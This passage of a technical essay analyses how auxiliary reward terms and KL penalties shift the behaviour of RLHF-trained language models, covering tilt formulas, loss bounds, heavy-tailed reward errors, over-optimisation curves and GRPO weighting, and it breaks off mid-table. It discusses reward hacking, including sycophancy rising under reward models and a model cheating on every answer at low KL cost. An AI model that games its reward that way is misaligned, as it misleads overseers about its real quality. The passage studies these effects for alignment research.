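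The researchers tested whether the covariance predicts if sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief, will rise or fall. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then drew several answers per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

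This is decent evidence for the sign of the formula, but not for the size of the shift under a KL penalty, because picking the best of several answers weights them by rank rather than by exp(R/β). It also involved no training.

Shapira and colleagues add that a model which is confident regardless of the user's opinion should hardly move, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. That holds when the tilt is moderate but can fail when it is large. A ratio of 5 raises the probability of the 2% behaviour to 75%, even though its p(1 − p) also starts close to zero.

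With two auxiliary terms, u₁ and u₂, the tilts multiply and the responses are symmetric. Raising the coefficient of either term changes the average of the other at the rate Cov(u₁, u₂)/β. If a stronger length penalty makes answers less well formatted, a stronger format bonus must make them longer, by the same amount per unit of coefficient.

The response formula also covers the case from the first section in which an auxiliary term raises the average primary reward. Setting f = r gives d E[r]/dλ = Cov(r, u)/β. Suppose a good answer has r = 1, a bad one has r = 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 0.455. The primary-only policy then gives the good answer 90% of the time. Adding a term that also gives 1 to the good answer, with λ = β, raises the odds of a good answer from 9 to 24.5. The policy now gives the good answer 96% of the time, and the average r rises by 0.061.

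The policy has moved from 0.368 to 0.527 nats away from the reference, which increases the KL penalty by 0.073 at 0.455 per nat. On the full primary objective, reward minus KL penalty, the policy is 0.012 worse than π_0. The rest of this section measures the primary loss on that objective.

### What the shift costs

The proof of the closed form already contains the exact loss. Its second step showed that, for any reward, a policy's score on the KL-regularised objective is a constant minus β times its divergence from the best policy. Apply this to the primary reward alone. The best policy is π_0, so the policy trained with the auxiliary term falls short of it by

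primary loss = β·KL(π_λ ‖ π_0)

Dandapanthula and colleagues use this identity for a slightly different problem, in which developers train on a proxy score because the true reward is expensive to measure. The identity holds whether the extra λu is an error in the reward or a deliberate addition. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves the same identity as a lemma and traces it to earlier work by O'Donoghue.

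To see how the loss grows with λ, one needs the rate at which the divergence grows. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives it for a general tilt. Converted to the present notation, the result is

d(primary loss)/dλ = λ·Var(u)/β

where Var(u) is the variance of u under π_λ. Since a variance is never negative, a larger coefficient never reduces the loss. By the response formula, Var(u)/β is also the rate at which the average of u rises. Each further point of u therefore costs λ points of the primary objective. The first points are nearly free, because λ is still close to zero, and the price goes up as the coefficient does.

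If λ is small enough that the variance has barely changed, adding up these costs gives

primary loss ≈ λ²·Var₀(u)/(2β)

with the variance taken under π_0. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) has the same leading term for the divergence between two tilted models whose rewards differ slightly. So the behaviour moves in proportion to λ and the loss grows with λ². Halving a small coefficient halves the shift and cuts the loss to a quarter.

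There is also an upper limit that needs no knowledge of the policy. If u has range U, meaning that its highest and lowest values differ by U, its variance can never exceed U²/4, a fact known as Popoviciu's inequality. Putting that into the rate and adding up gives

primary loss ≤ λ²U²/(8β)

For the behaviour that starts at 2%, with U = 1, the three quantities compare as follows. All losses are in multiples of β.

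| λ/β | Share of answers | Exact loss | Small-λ estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.55 | 0.088 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 75% | 2.4 | 0.25 | 3.1 |

The estimate is good at the top of the table but about ten times too low at the bottom, because the variance rises from 0.02 to nearly 0.25 as the behaviour becomes common. The upper limit is too high. When the coefficient is large enough that λU exceeds 8β, the earlier limit of λU, which also holds on the regularised objective, is the lower of the two. In this example, the loss also cannot exceed 3.9β, because the divergence from π_0 is only ln(1/0.02) = 3.9 nats even if every answer ends up with the behaviour.

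Since these amounts are multiples of β, a large shift lowers the primary objective only slightly when the KL penalty is weak. With β = 0.001, going from 2% to 75% lowers it by 0.0024 points. This is plausible because a weak penalty also limits how bad the behaviour can be. If half of the reference policy's answers show the behaviour and 2% of π_0's still do, those answers can be only β·ln 49, or 0.0039 points, worse than the rest. If they were much worse, training on r alone would have eliminated them.

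An auxiliary term is dangerous when it rewards bad answers that the primary reward would otherwise have nearly eliminated. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model that rarely produces a bad answer and is trained on a score that mistakenly rewards bad answers. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are bad, the primary reward r is −1 for bad answers and 0 for good ones, and the auxiliary term adds 1.5 to each bad answer. The term averages only 0.015 over the reference policy's answers. With β = 0.1, the policy trained on the primary reward alone gives a bad answer about once in two million. Adding the term raises the total reward for each bad answer to 0.5, and bad answers then make up 60% of the output.

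The exact loss is 0.81 points. The small-λ estimate, which is based on the very small variance of u under π_0, gives 0.000005. That estimate assumes that λU/β is well below 1, but here it is 15.

### Tasks with many steps

So far an answer has counted as a single choice. For a language model that writes without interruption, this loses nothing, because its own tokens determine the whole text. When a user or a tool replies in between, the policy chooses its own actions but not the replies, so it cannot tilt whole conversations freely. The tilt then applies at each step. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, use this form inside an algorithm that learns by imitating an expert:

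π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the expected later reward, minus the expected later KL penalties. The auxiliary score u can therefore make an action more common even if u is zero for that action, as long as the action leads to states where u is high.

The exact formula for the loss carries over from a single choice to tasks with many steps. *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (2022) proves that, for a discounted task with an entropy bonus, the loss equals the regularisation coefficient divided by 1 − γ, times the average divergence from the best policy over the states visited. With γ = 0.99, a divergence of 0.01 nats per step gives the same loss as a divergence of 1 nat in a single choice. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) states the loss as β times the divergence between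 two distributions over whole trajectories, which allows for an environment that responds at random.

The divergence does not directly say how much the probabilities at one step can change. Xu proves a limit on that, using the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. His setting is entropy regularisation, where the policy earns a bonus, with coefficient α, for spreading its probability over many actions. If two rewards never differ by more than D, then in every state

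total variation ≤ D/(2α(1 − γ))

The proof starts from the fact that the action values change by at most D/(1 − γ), as in the case without regularisation. The best policy is an exponential tilt of those values, with α in place of β. If the values change by at most x, the tilted policy changes by at most x/(2α) in total variation. This is a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the output changes by no more than a constant times the change in the input, and it rules out the jumps that occur without regularisation.

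Xu's limit also covers a KL penalty, which equals an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β·ln π_ref(a|s). This extra reward is the same with and without the auxiliary term, so D does not change. Centering the score on zero tightens the limit. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the best policy in an endless task, so a score between 0 and U gives the same best policy as one between −U/2 and U/2. Centering reduces D to λU/2 and the limit to λU/(4β(1 − γ)).

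For a single answer, with no later steps, the limit is λU/(4β). At λ/β = 1 and U = 1, this is 25 percentage points. The largest actual shift is 24.5 points, when a behaviour goes from 38% to 62%, so the limit is close to the best possible. The 2% behaviour moves by only 3.3 points at that ratio because it starts far from 50%. From λ/β = 4 upwards, the limit is 100 points or more, so it no longer constrains the shift.

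In long tasks the limit stops being informative at a much smaller coefficient, and with γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, 0.004 is enough. An actual policy may move far less than the limit allows, since the limit assumes that the auxiliary score can differ by its full range at every future step. Xu also notes a drawback of the smoothness. A regularised policy keeps giving some probability to actions with lower estimated value, which can make its output less decisive, and raising α to tighten the limit makes this worse.

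### How far the formulas apply to trained models

These results describe the best policy for an objective with a KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption that training reaches this policy. Several recent recipes have no KL penalty, which makes the ratio λ/β infinite, and the formula then puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers that the reference policy can produce. Real runs do not get that far. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 in which the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes.

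Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the formula is still a reasonable model because training starts at the reference policy and rarely runs to convergence, so the result usually stays close to the reference. But closeness gives no reason to expect the particular proportions that the formula predicts, since many policies lie at any given distance from the reference and only one of them is the tilt. A run that stops early may also have optimized r and u to different degrees.

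The loss identity shows how close to the optimum a run must come for the predicted shares to hold. Applied to the combined objective, it implies that a policy scoring ε below the optimum is exactly ε/β nats from π_λ. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is 0.1 nats, and the predicted shares should be roughly right. With β = 0.001, the same shortfall allows 10 nats, which is enough to turn a behaviour found in one answer in 22,000 into one found in every answer. The predicted shifts are largest where the penalty is weakest, and there a nearly perfect score is no evidence that the policy shifted as predicted.

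The closed form also assumes that the policy can set its probabilities separately for every prompt, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. A real model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so rewarding a style on one kind of prompt may change the style on another, where the response formula predicts no change. If no setting of the weights gives π_λ, the best representable policy is the one with the smallest divergence from π_λ, as Lambert's derivation implies. That policy need not be a tilt of the best representable policy for r, and the exact loss no longer applies. The upper bound of λ times the rise in u still holds, because its proof only compares the best available policies with each other.

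A tilt can only multiply the probabilities the reference policy already assigns. Zhou and colleagues adopt the standard convention that the divergence is infinite if a policy does something the reference policy never does, so no finite coefficient can introduce such a behaviour. Language models seldom give a text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the problem is very small probabilities. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a coverage number, which is how many times more likely the tilt makes an answer, averaged over the tilted policy's answers.

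Raising the 2% behaviour to 75% gives a coverage number of 28. For a behaviour that appears in one answer in a million, the formula predicts a share of 50% at λ/β = 13.8, with a coverage number of 250,000. But training can only reward answers the model produces. A run that samples 100,000 answers at the original rate has a 90% chance of never producing the behaviour, in which case the auxiliary term cannot reinforce it, whatever its coefficient.

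## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees as optimisation pressure grows

The formulas for the best policy give exact shifts, but real training runs rarely end at that policy. Regardless of how a policy was trained, a measured KL divergence of K nats from another policy limits how much any behaviour or average score can differ between the two. This limit grows with the square root of K and depends on how rare extreme scores are.

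### Limits for bounded and light-tailed scores

Pinsker's inequality limits how much the frequency of any behaviour can differ between two policies. If the policies are K nats apart, the difference is at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the shift to 10 percentage points, and 0.5 nats limits it to 50. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points, so from there upwards it rules nothing out. The same inequality limits the difference in a score's average to U√(K/2), where U is the difference between the score's highest and lowest possible values. Aminian and colleagues use this version to limit how much reward an aligned policy can gain over the reference policy.

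Many scores, such as those of a learned reward model, have no fixed maximum. A similar limit still holds if the score has light tails, meaning here that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The technical term is sub-Gaussian. In that case the average can rise by at most

σ√(2K)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof. Let f be the score and μ its average under the reference policy.

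1. For any quantity g that one can compute from an answer, the average of g under the new policy is at most K + ln E_ref[exp(g)], where E_ref is the average under the reference policy.
2. Choose g = t(f − μ) for some positive number t. With light tails, ln E_ref[exp(g)] is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the average of f has risen by at most K/t + tσ²/2.
3. This is true for every t, so the smallest value counts. It occurs at t = √(2K)/σ and equals σ√(2K).

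A policy that has moved 0.5 nats can have raised the average reward by at most one standard deviation. The maximum gain is two standard deviations at 2 nats and four at 8 nats, so doubling it takes four times the divergence. The exponential tilt of the previous section reaches this maximum exactly when the total reward has a normal distribution. For a score with range U, σ can always be set to U/2, which turns the formula into U√(K/2), the version that follows from Pinsker's inequality.

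The score f could be something outside the reward, such as the length of an answer or the number of times it mentions goblins. Applying the result to −f limits how far the average of f can fall. When f is the primary reward, this limits the loss of primary reward.

### Divergence from the reference and from the primary-only policy

Training software normally records the divergence from π_ref. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, that researchers follow this number closely and that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. But the number does not measure the effect of an auxiliary term, which is the difference between π_λ and π_0.

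Suppose the reference policy chooses between two answers with equal probability. Training on r alone raises the first answer to 90%, while training on r + λu raises the second to 90%. Each run ends 0.37 nats from the reference policy, so the logged KL is the same for both. But the two trained policies are 1.76 nats apart, and the behaviour shift is 80 percentage points. Two policies can also both be far from π_ref and almost identical to each other.

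The two logs do give a limit on the shift. If the runs end K₀ and K_λ nats from the reference policy, applying Pinsker's inequality to each gives a behaviour shift of at most √(K₀/2) + √(K_λ/2). In the example, this is 86 points. Once both runs have moved 0.5 nats, the limit reaches 100 points, which is the largest shift possible.

A developer needs a second run without the auxiliary term to measure the divergence from π_0. They can then sample answers from π_λ and average ln(π_λ(y)/π_0(y)). For the best policies, multiplying this divergence by β gives the exact primary loss.

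### Raising a rare behaviour

For a single behaviour there is a sharper result than Pinsker's. If its share rises from p to q, the divergence must be at least

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The divergence equals this minimum when training changes how often the behaviour occurs but not the relative probabilities among answers that show it or among answers that don't. Raising a behaviour from one answer in a million to one in two takes 0.5 × ln(500,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5), or about 6.2 nats. If the answers are 500 tokens long, that averages 0.012 nats per token. All 6.2 nats may come from the one token where an answer turns towards the behaviour, but a log of the per-token average would show only 0.012.

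The table gives the highest share that a behaviour can reach within a given divergence from the reference policy.

| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker's limit on the rise | Highest share, starting from 2% | Highest share, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 points | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 71 points | 43% | 9.5% |
| 3.9 | none | 100% | 33% |
| 6.2 | none | 100% | 50% |
| 13.8 | none | 100% | 100% |

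Pinsker's limit is far too loose for rare behaviours, because it has to hold whatever a behaviour's starting frequency. Even so, a divergence of 0.1 nats can make a one-in-a-million behaviour 12,000 times as common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence. They add that other changes can increase the divergence a lot without affecting the reward.

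Scoring answers in groups can also amplify rare behaviours more than scoring them one at a time. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the best policy when a group of k answers earns 1 point if at least one of them succeeds. With β = 0.1 and single answers, their formula raises the probability of a rewarded behaviour from one in a million to 2.2%. With groups of eight, the probability rises to 23%, because when successes are rare, making each answer more likely to succeed increases the expected score more for a group than for a single answer. They propose group scoring to help models find rare solutions to hard problems. An auxiliary term scored by the best of several answers would make a rare habit more common in the same way.

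One argument from online discussions of AI safety is that a KL penalty works mostly sentence by sentence, so it keeps the text natural but hardly constrains the model's goals. On this view, a model could still write long, fluent paragraphs concluding that it should cheat.

A limit on KL divergence can rule out some kinds of nonsense and still allow a model to cheat on every answer. If a model always writes the same 500 tokens of nonsense, and the reference policy gives each token a probability of one in 100,000, the divergence is about 5,800 nats. If the model instead always cheats, and the reference policy cheats once in a million answers, the divergence can be as low as 13.8 nats, because the rest of the answer after the decision to cheat can be ordinary text that the reference policy would also have written at that point.

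But the penalty still applies to plans. If the reference policy would cheat in one answer in a million, cheating every time incurs a penalty of 13.8β, which is 1.38 points at β = 0.1. If cheating gains only 1 point, the best policy at that β cheats in 2.2% of answers. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.014 points, which hardly discourages cheating. A plan that needs three separate one-in-a-million decisions incurs three times the penalty. So a KL penalty can restrain a plan if β is large and the reference policy would almost never have followed it, but a weak penalty does little to discourage any plan that begins with one unusual decision and then continues as the reference policy would.

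In tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can also add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a simulated controller that gives insulin to people with diabetes. The training reward included the cost of insulin, while the true objective was the patient's health. In any given state, one trained policy chose doses only slightly lower than the original policy's, but over time typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the average divergence per action did not capture most of this shift, because the patient's condition had changed much more than the dose chosen in a given state.

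### Rewards with heavy tails

The σ√(2K) limit does not hold if very high scores are too common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a proxy score equal to an answer's true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function e^(−ax).

Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a billion. A new policy produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy. Its average error rises by about 15 points, and its divergence is only 0.15 nats. Another policy produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of its answers. This also raises the average error by about 15 points, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. A policy can therefore get the same gain with less divergence by producing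 more extreme errors less often.

This trick fails with an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). The same two policies would each gain about 10 points and be about 10 nats from the reference policy.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They extend the proof to language models, where each action adds a token to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

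If the error is heavy-tailed but true quality is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy must have almost the same average quality, but its proxy score can be enormous. The KL penalty then prevents a collapse in quality, but the whole gain in reward comes from the error, and the trained model is no better than the one training started from. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

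The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which might allow quality to rise too. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on the divergence. Once the score is high, a policy at the limit can gain more by making its rare errors larger than by improving its usual answers, so training may reduce quality to keep the policy within the limit.

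If the error has light tails and is independent of quality, the best policy raises quality just as much as it would without the error, because the tilt exp((quality + error)/β) splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error. As β approaches zero, average quality grows without limit if quality has no maximum.

Independence is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution. For mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and it is exactly zero for all others. Selecting answers with very high scores yields almost only mediocre ones with large errors, even though all the tails are light and the score is right on average at every level of quality.

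To check whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers tested two open ones, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous.

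They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). Using it in 1% of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 and give the policy a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. For the same divergence, one could keep only the best of every 630,000 answers.

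The search therefore suggests that these two models do not meet the theorem's premise. The evidence is limited to two reward models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. The evidence also concerns the score as a whole, and Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual, though possible, for a light-tailed score to contain a heavy-tailed error.

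The theorem splits a flawed primary reward into true quality and error. The same split applies to an added term, with r in place of true quality and λu in place of the error. Most auxiliary scores, such as a format bonus, the share of words in the right language or a capped length penalty, have a fixed range. They therefore have no heavy tail and cannot produce this effect. An uncapped score could, but clipping it to a fixed range would remove the risk. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can also distort the objective. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

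If u is independent of r under π_0, the tilt exp(λu/β) is also independent of r, so the average primary reward is the same for any λ. The behaviour that u scores can still change a lot.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases between these extremes. It describes a tail by a number θ, where the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as exp(−x^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, and values below 1 mean heavy tails. The highest of n sampled scores grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 samples to 1,000 triples ln n, which multiplies this bound by 1.7 for θ = 2 and by 9 for θ = 0.5.

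### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), which grows slowly even when an answer becomes vastly more common. The chi-squared divergence is the coverage number from the previous section minus 1, so it averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1

Raising a behaviour's probability from 2% to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.33. Raising it from one in a million to one in two gives a KL divergence of 6.2 and a chi-squared divergence of 250,000. The chi-squared divergence is therefore far larger when a nearly absent behaviour becomes common than when a familiar behaviour becomes more frequent.

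Heavy-tailed errors require a limit on chi-squared divergence. In the example with errors above 1,000 and above 100,000, moving to the more extreme errors lowers the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0024 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from 100,000 to 10 million. In general, a score's average can rise by at most σ√χ², where σ is the score's standard deviation under the reference policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This bound holds even for heavy-tailed scores, as long as σ is finite.

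Zhang and colleagues prove similar limits with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes ln(1 + χ²) and has the KL divergence as a limiting case. They report that Rényi penalties kept the proxy score closer to the true score than a KL penalty did in experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and with strings built to deceive the reward model.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum gain in true reward. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ above zero on the reference policy's behaviour. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

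true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

The result also applies to an added term if one treats the total reward r + λu as a proxy for r. Suppose r and u are uncorrelated under the reference policy, and the standard deviation of λu is three-quarters that of r. The correlation between the total and r is then 0.8. If training reaches a chi-squared divergence of 4 and raises the total by 1.5 standard deviations, r must have risen by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If the total rises by only 1 standard deviation, the lower bound is −0.25, so r may have fallen. A positive bound means that training improved r relative to π_ref. Determining whether the auxiliary term reduced that improvement would require a comparison with π_0.

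Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings, with five training runs for each choice of penalty and coefficient. In the language-model setting, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The median true reward was 16.37 for the original policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. At the best coefficient for each method, it was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. Nearly all of the improvement over unpenalised training came from using either penalty. The difference of 0.13 between them is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), though the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07).

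For the insulin controller, what the penalty compared mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. With a KL penalty on the choice of dose, the true reward was −73,400, slightly worse than the original policy's −72,600. Laidlaw and colleagues then penalised changes in the system's occupancy measure, which is how often it reached each combination of glucose level and dose. The true reward was then −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. Penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

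### Over-optimisation curves

An upper limit on quality gains doesn't guarantee any gain. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured whether quality rose, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

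They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one that the small model scores highest. With either method, the gold score first rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. Writing d for √K, where K is the divergence from the reference policy, they fitted these curves:

- for best-of-n sampling, gold score = d(a − b·d)
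- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b have different values for the two methods. The term a·d grows with √K, as the σ√(2K) limit does, and the term with b represents the damage from over-optimisation. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gold score at 6.25 nats and lose the entire gain by 25 nats, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. This ratio is the same for any a and b. For reinforcement learning, the ratio is e², or about 7.4, so the decline after the peak is slower.

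The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The other curve cannot be right near zero because its slope is infinite there.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

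Gao and colleagues also show that random error alone would not explain the decline. If the error is independent of the gold score and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises by half a point for every point gained on the proxy, however hard one optimises, so it never falls. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Because the reward models they tested have light tails, Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse.

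Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence of best-of-n sampling with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula, which they treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The gap can be large when many answers have the same score. For example, with a yes-or-no score, sampling about 693,000 answers raises the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to one in two. The formula gives 12.4 nats for this, twice the true value of 6.2. The formula should be close for long texts with finely graded scores, where ties are rare and no single answer is likely.

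Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling also limits how much more likely any one answer can become. An answer has to appear among n ordinary samples to be chosen, so its probability can rise by a factor of n at most.

For the same improvement in the proxy score, reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-n sampling did. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of the divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. A divergence of 10 nats reflects a different amount of pressure on the reward in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling.

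"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a larger KL penalty gave a policy a higher proxy score at any given divergence, but no better gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. The paper cautions that this result might depend on its training settings, and all its other reinforcement-learning experiments omitted the penalty.

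### Later corrections

Lambert, by contrast, writes that a larger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the kind of penalty matters. They penalised divergence from both the reference policy and the current policy, which amounts to a single penalty with a reference that blends the two and moves as training proceeds.

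On a helpfulness task, the two versions of this method reached average rewards of 9.52 and 9.58, compared with 9.07 for the standard method, and they earned more reward at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also found higher proxy scores at the same divergence, so that alone would not contradict their results. In a more relevant test, another language model compared outputs on 1,000 test prompts and preferred the new versions to the standard one in 59% and 60% of comparisons. That judge has biases, so this suggests a real improvement but does not prove it.

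A moving reference also weakens the guarantees. Suppose the total reward has a normal distribution, and each stage of training moves the policy in the same direction, to K nats from the latest reference. The shifts add up, and the divergence grows with the square of the total shift, so after k stages the policy is k²K nats from where it began. Ten stages of 0.1 nats each would leave it 10 nats from its starting point. DeepSeek-R1's training replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, so the model could have moved much further than the divergence recorded at any one time.

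Aouad and colleagues add something that the 2022 experiments had not pinned down, which is how the amount of preference data limits the gain. If the reward model learned from M comparisons, they prove that true reward can rise by at most

σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that would be suitable answers to a given prompt. The reason is that the data carry information only about the responses that appear in them, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Choosing the best of a limited number of responses can only gain so much. Beyond a certain divergence, further optimisation therefore cannot improve true reward, whatever happens to the proxy. Extra data raise this ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about a quarter.

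The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The tests focused on the amount of preference data, and growth with √(ln M) fitted the results better than the alternatives. The researchers optimised by best-of-n sampling and tilting, so the tests do not show what happens in reinforcement learning. The formula describes a gain that levels off, whereas the curves from 2022 eventually fall.

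*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows why such curves are hard to obtain from training records. It plots gold scores against recorded KL values for policies and reward models of several sizes, but fits no law to them. Some of the recorded KL values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and the processing of the records could not be fully reconstructed.

All these curves describe a primary reward that misrepresents what people want. Their constants don't measure how much r falls when a developer adds a length or format term. In that case r is logged, so the developer can plot it during training and see any decline, whereas the decline in the 2022 experiments showed up only in the gold model's scores.

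The curves are more directly relevant when the auxiliary score comes from a learned model, as safety scores often do. Raising λ puts more optimisation pressure on that model. Past some point, its score may keep rising while the answers become less safe, which is one reason to use constrained training with several reward models.

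## Why the coefficient is not the effective weight

In the formulas for the best policy, one point of u is always worth λ points of r. In a training run, however, a term with λ = 0.001 can supply almost none of the training signal on one prompt and all of it on the next. Its influence depends on how much the rewards differ among the answers the model sampled, and on how the training algorithm rescales those differences.

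### Only differences in reward move the policy

A policy-gradient method samples several answers to a prompt and scores them. It then raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. In the simplest version, the advantage is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If every sampled answer gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if that reward is high.

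The influence of each term therefore depends on its spread. For a given prompt, let σ_r and σ_u be the standard deviations of r and u among the policy's answers. The primary reward typically contributes about σ_r to an advantage and the auxiliary term about λσ_u, so the effective weight of the auxiliary term is

λσ_u / (σ_r + λσ_u)

Suppose a bonus of 0.1 rewards answers that include a diagram, and half of the answers do. Then λσ_u is 0.05. If the model solves the problem half the time, σ_r is 0.5 and the bonus has an effective weight of 9%. If the model solves it 99% of the time, σ_r is about 0.1 and the effective weight is 33%, even though the coefficient is still 0.1.

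### Eight answers to one prompt

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This division is called group normalisation. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, write out the resulting advantage for a reward with an added term:

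advantage = [(r − μ_r) + λ(u − μ_u)] / √(σ_r² + λ²σ_u² + 2λσ_ru)

Here μ_r and μ_u are the group averages and σ_ru is the covariance of r and u.

Suppose a model writes eight answers, with lengths of 100, 200, and so on up to 800 tokens. The primary reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The auxiliary score u is minus the length in hundreds of tokens, and its coefficient λ is 0.001, so the longest answer loses only 0.007 points more than the shortest. The standard deviation of u, σ_u, is 2.29, so λσ_u is about 0.0023.

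| Correct answers | σ_r | Effective weight of the length term | Advantage gained by being 700 tokens shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
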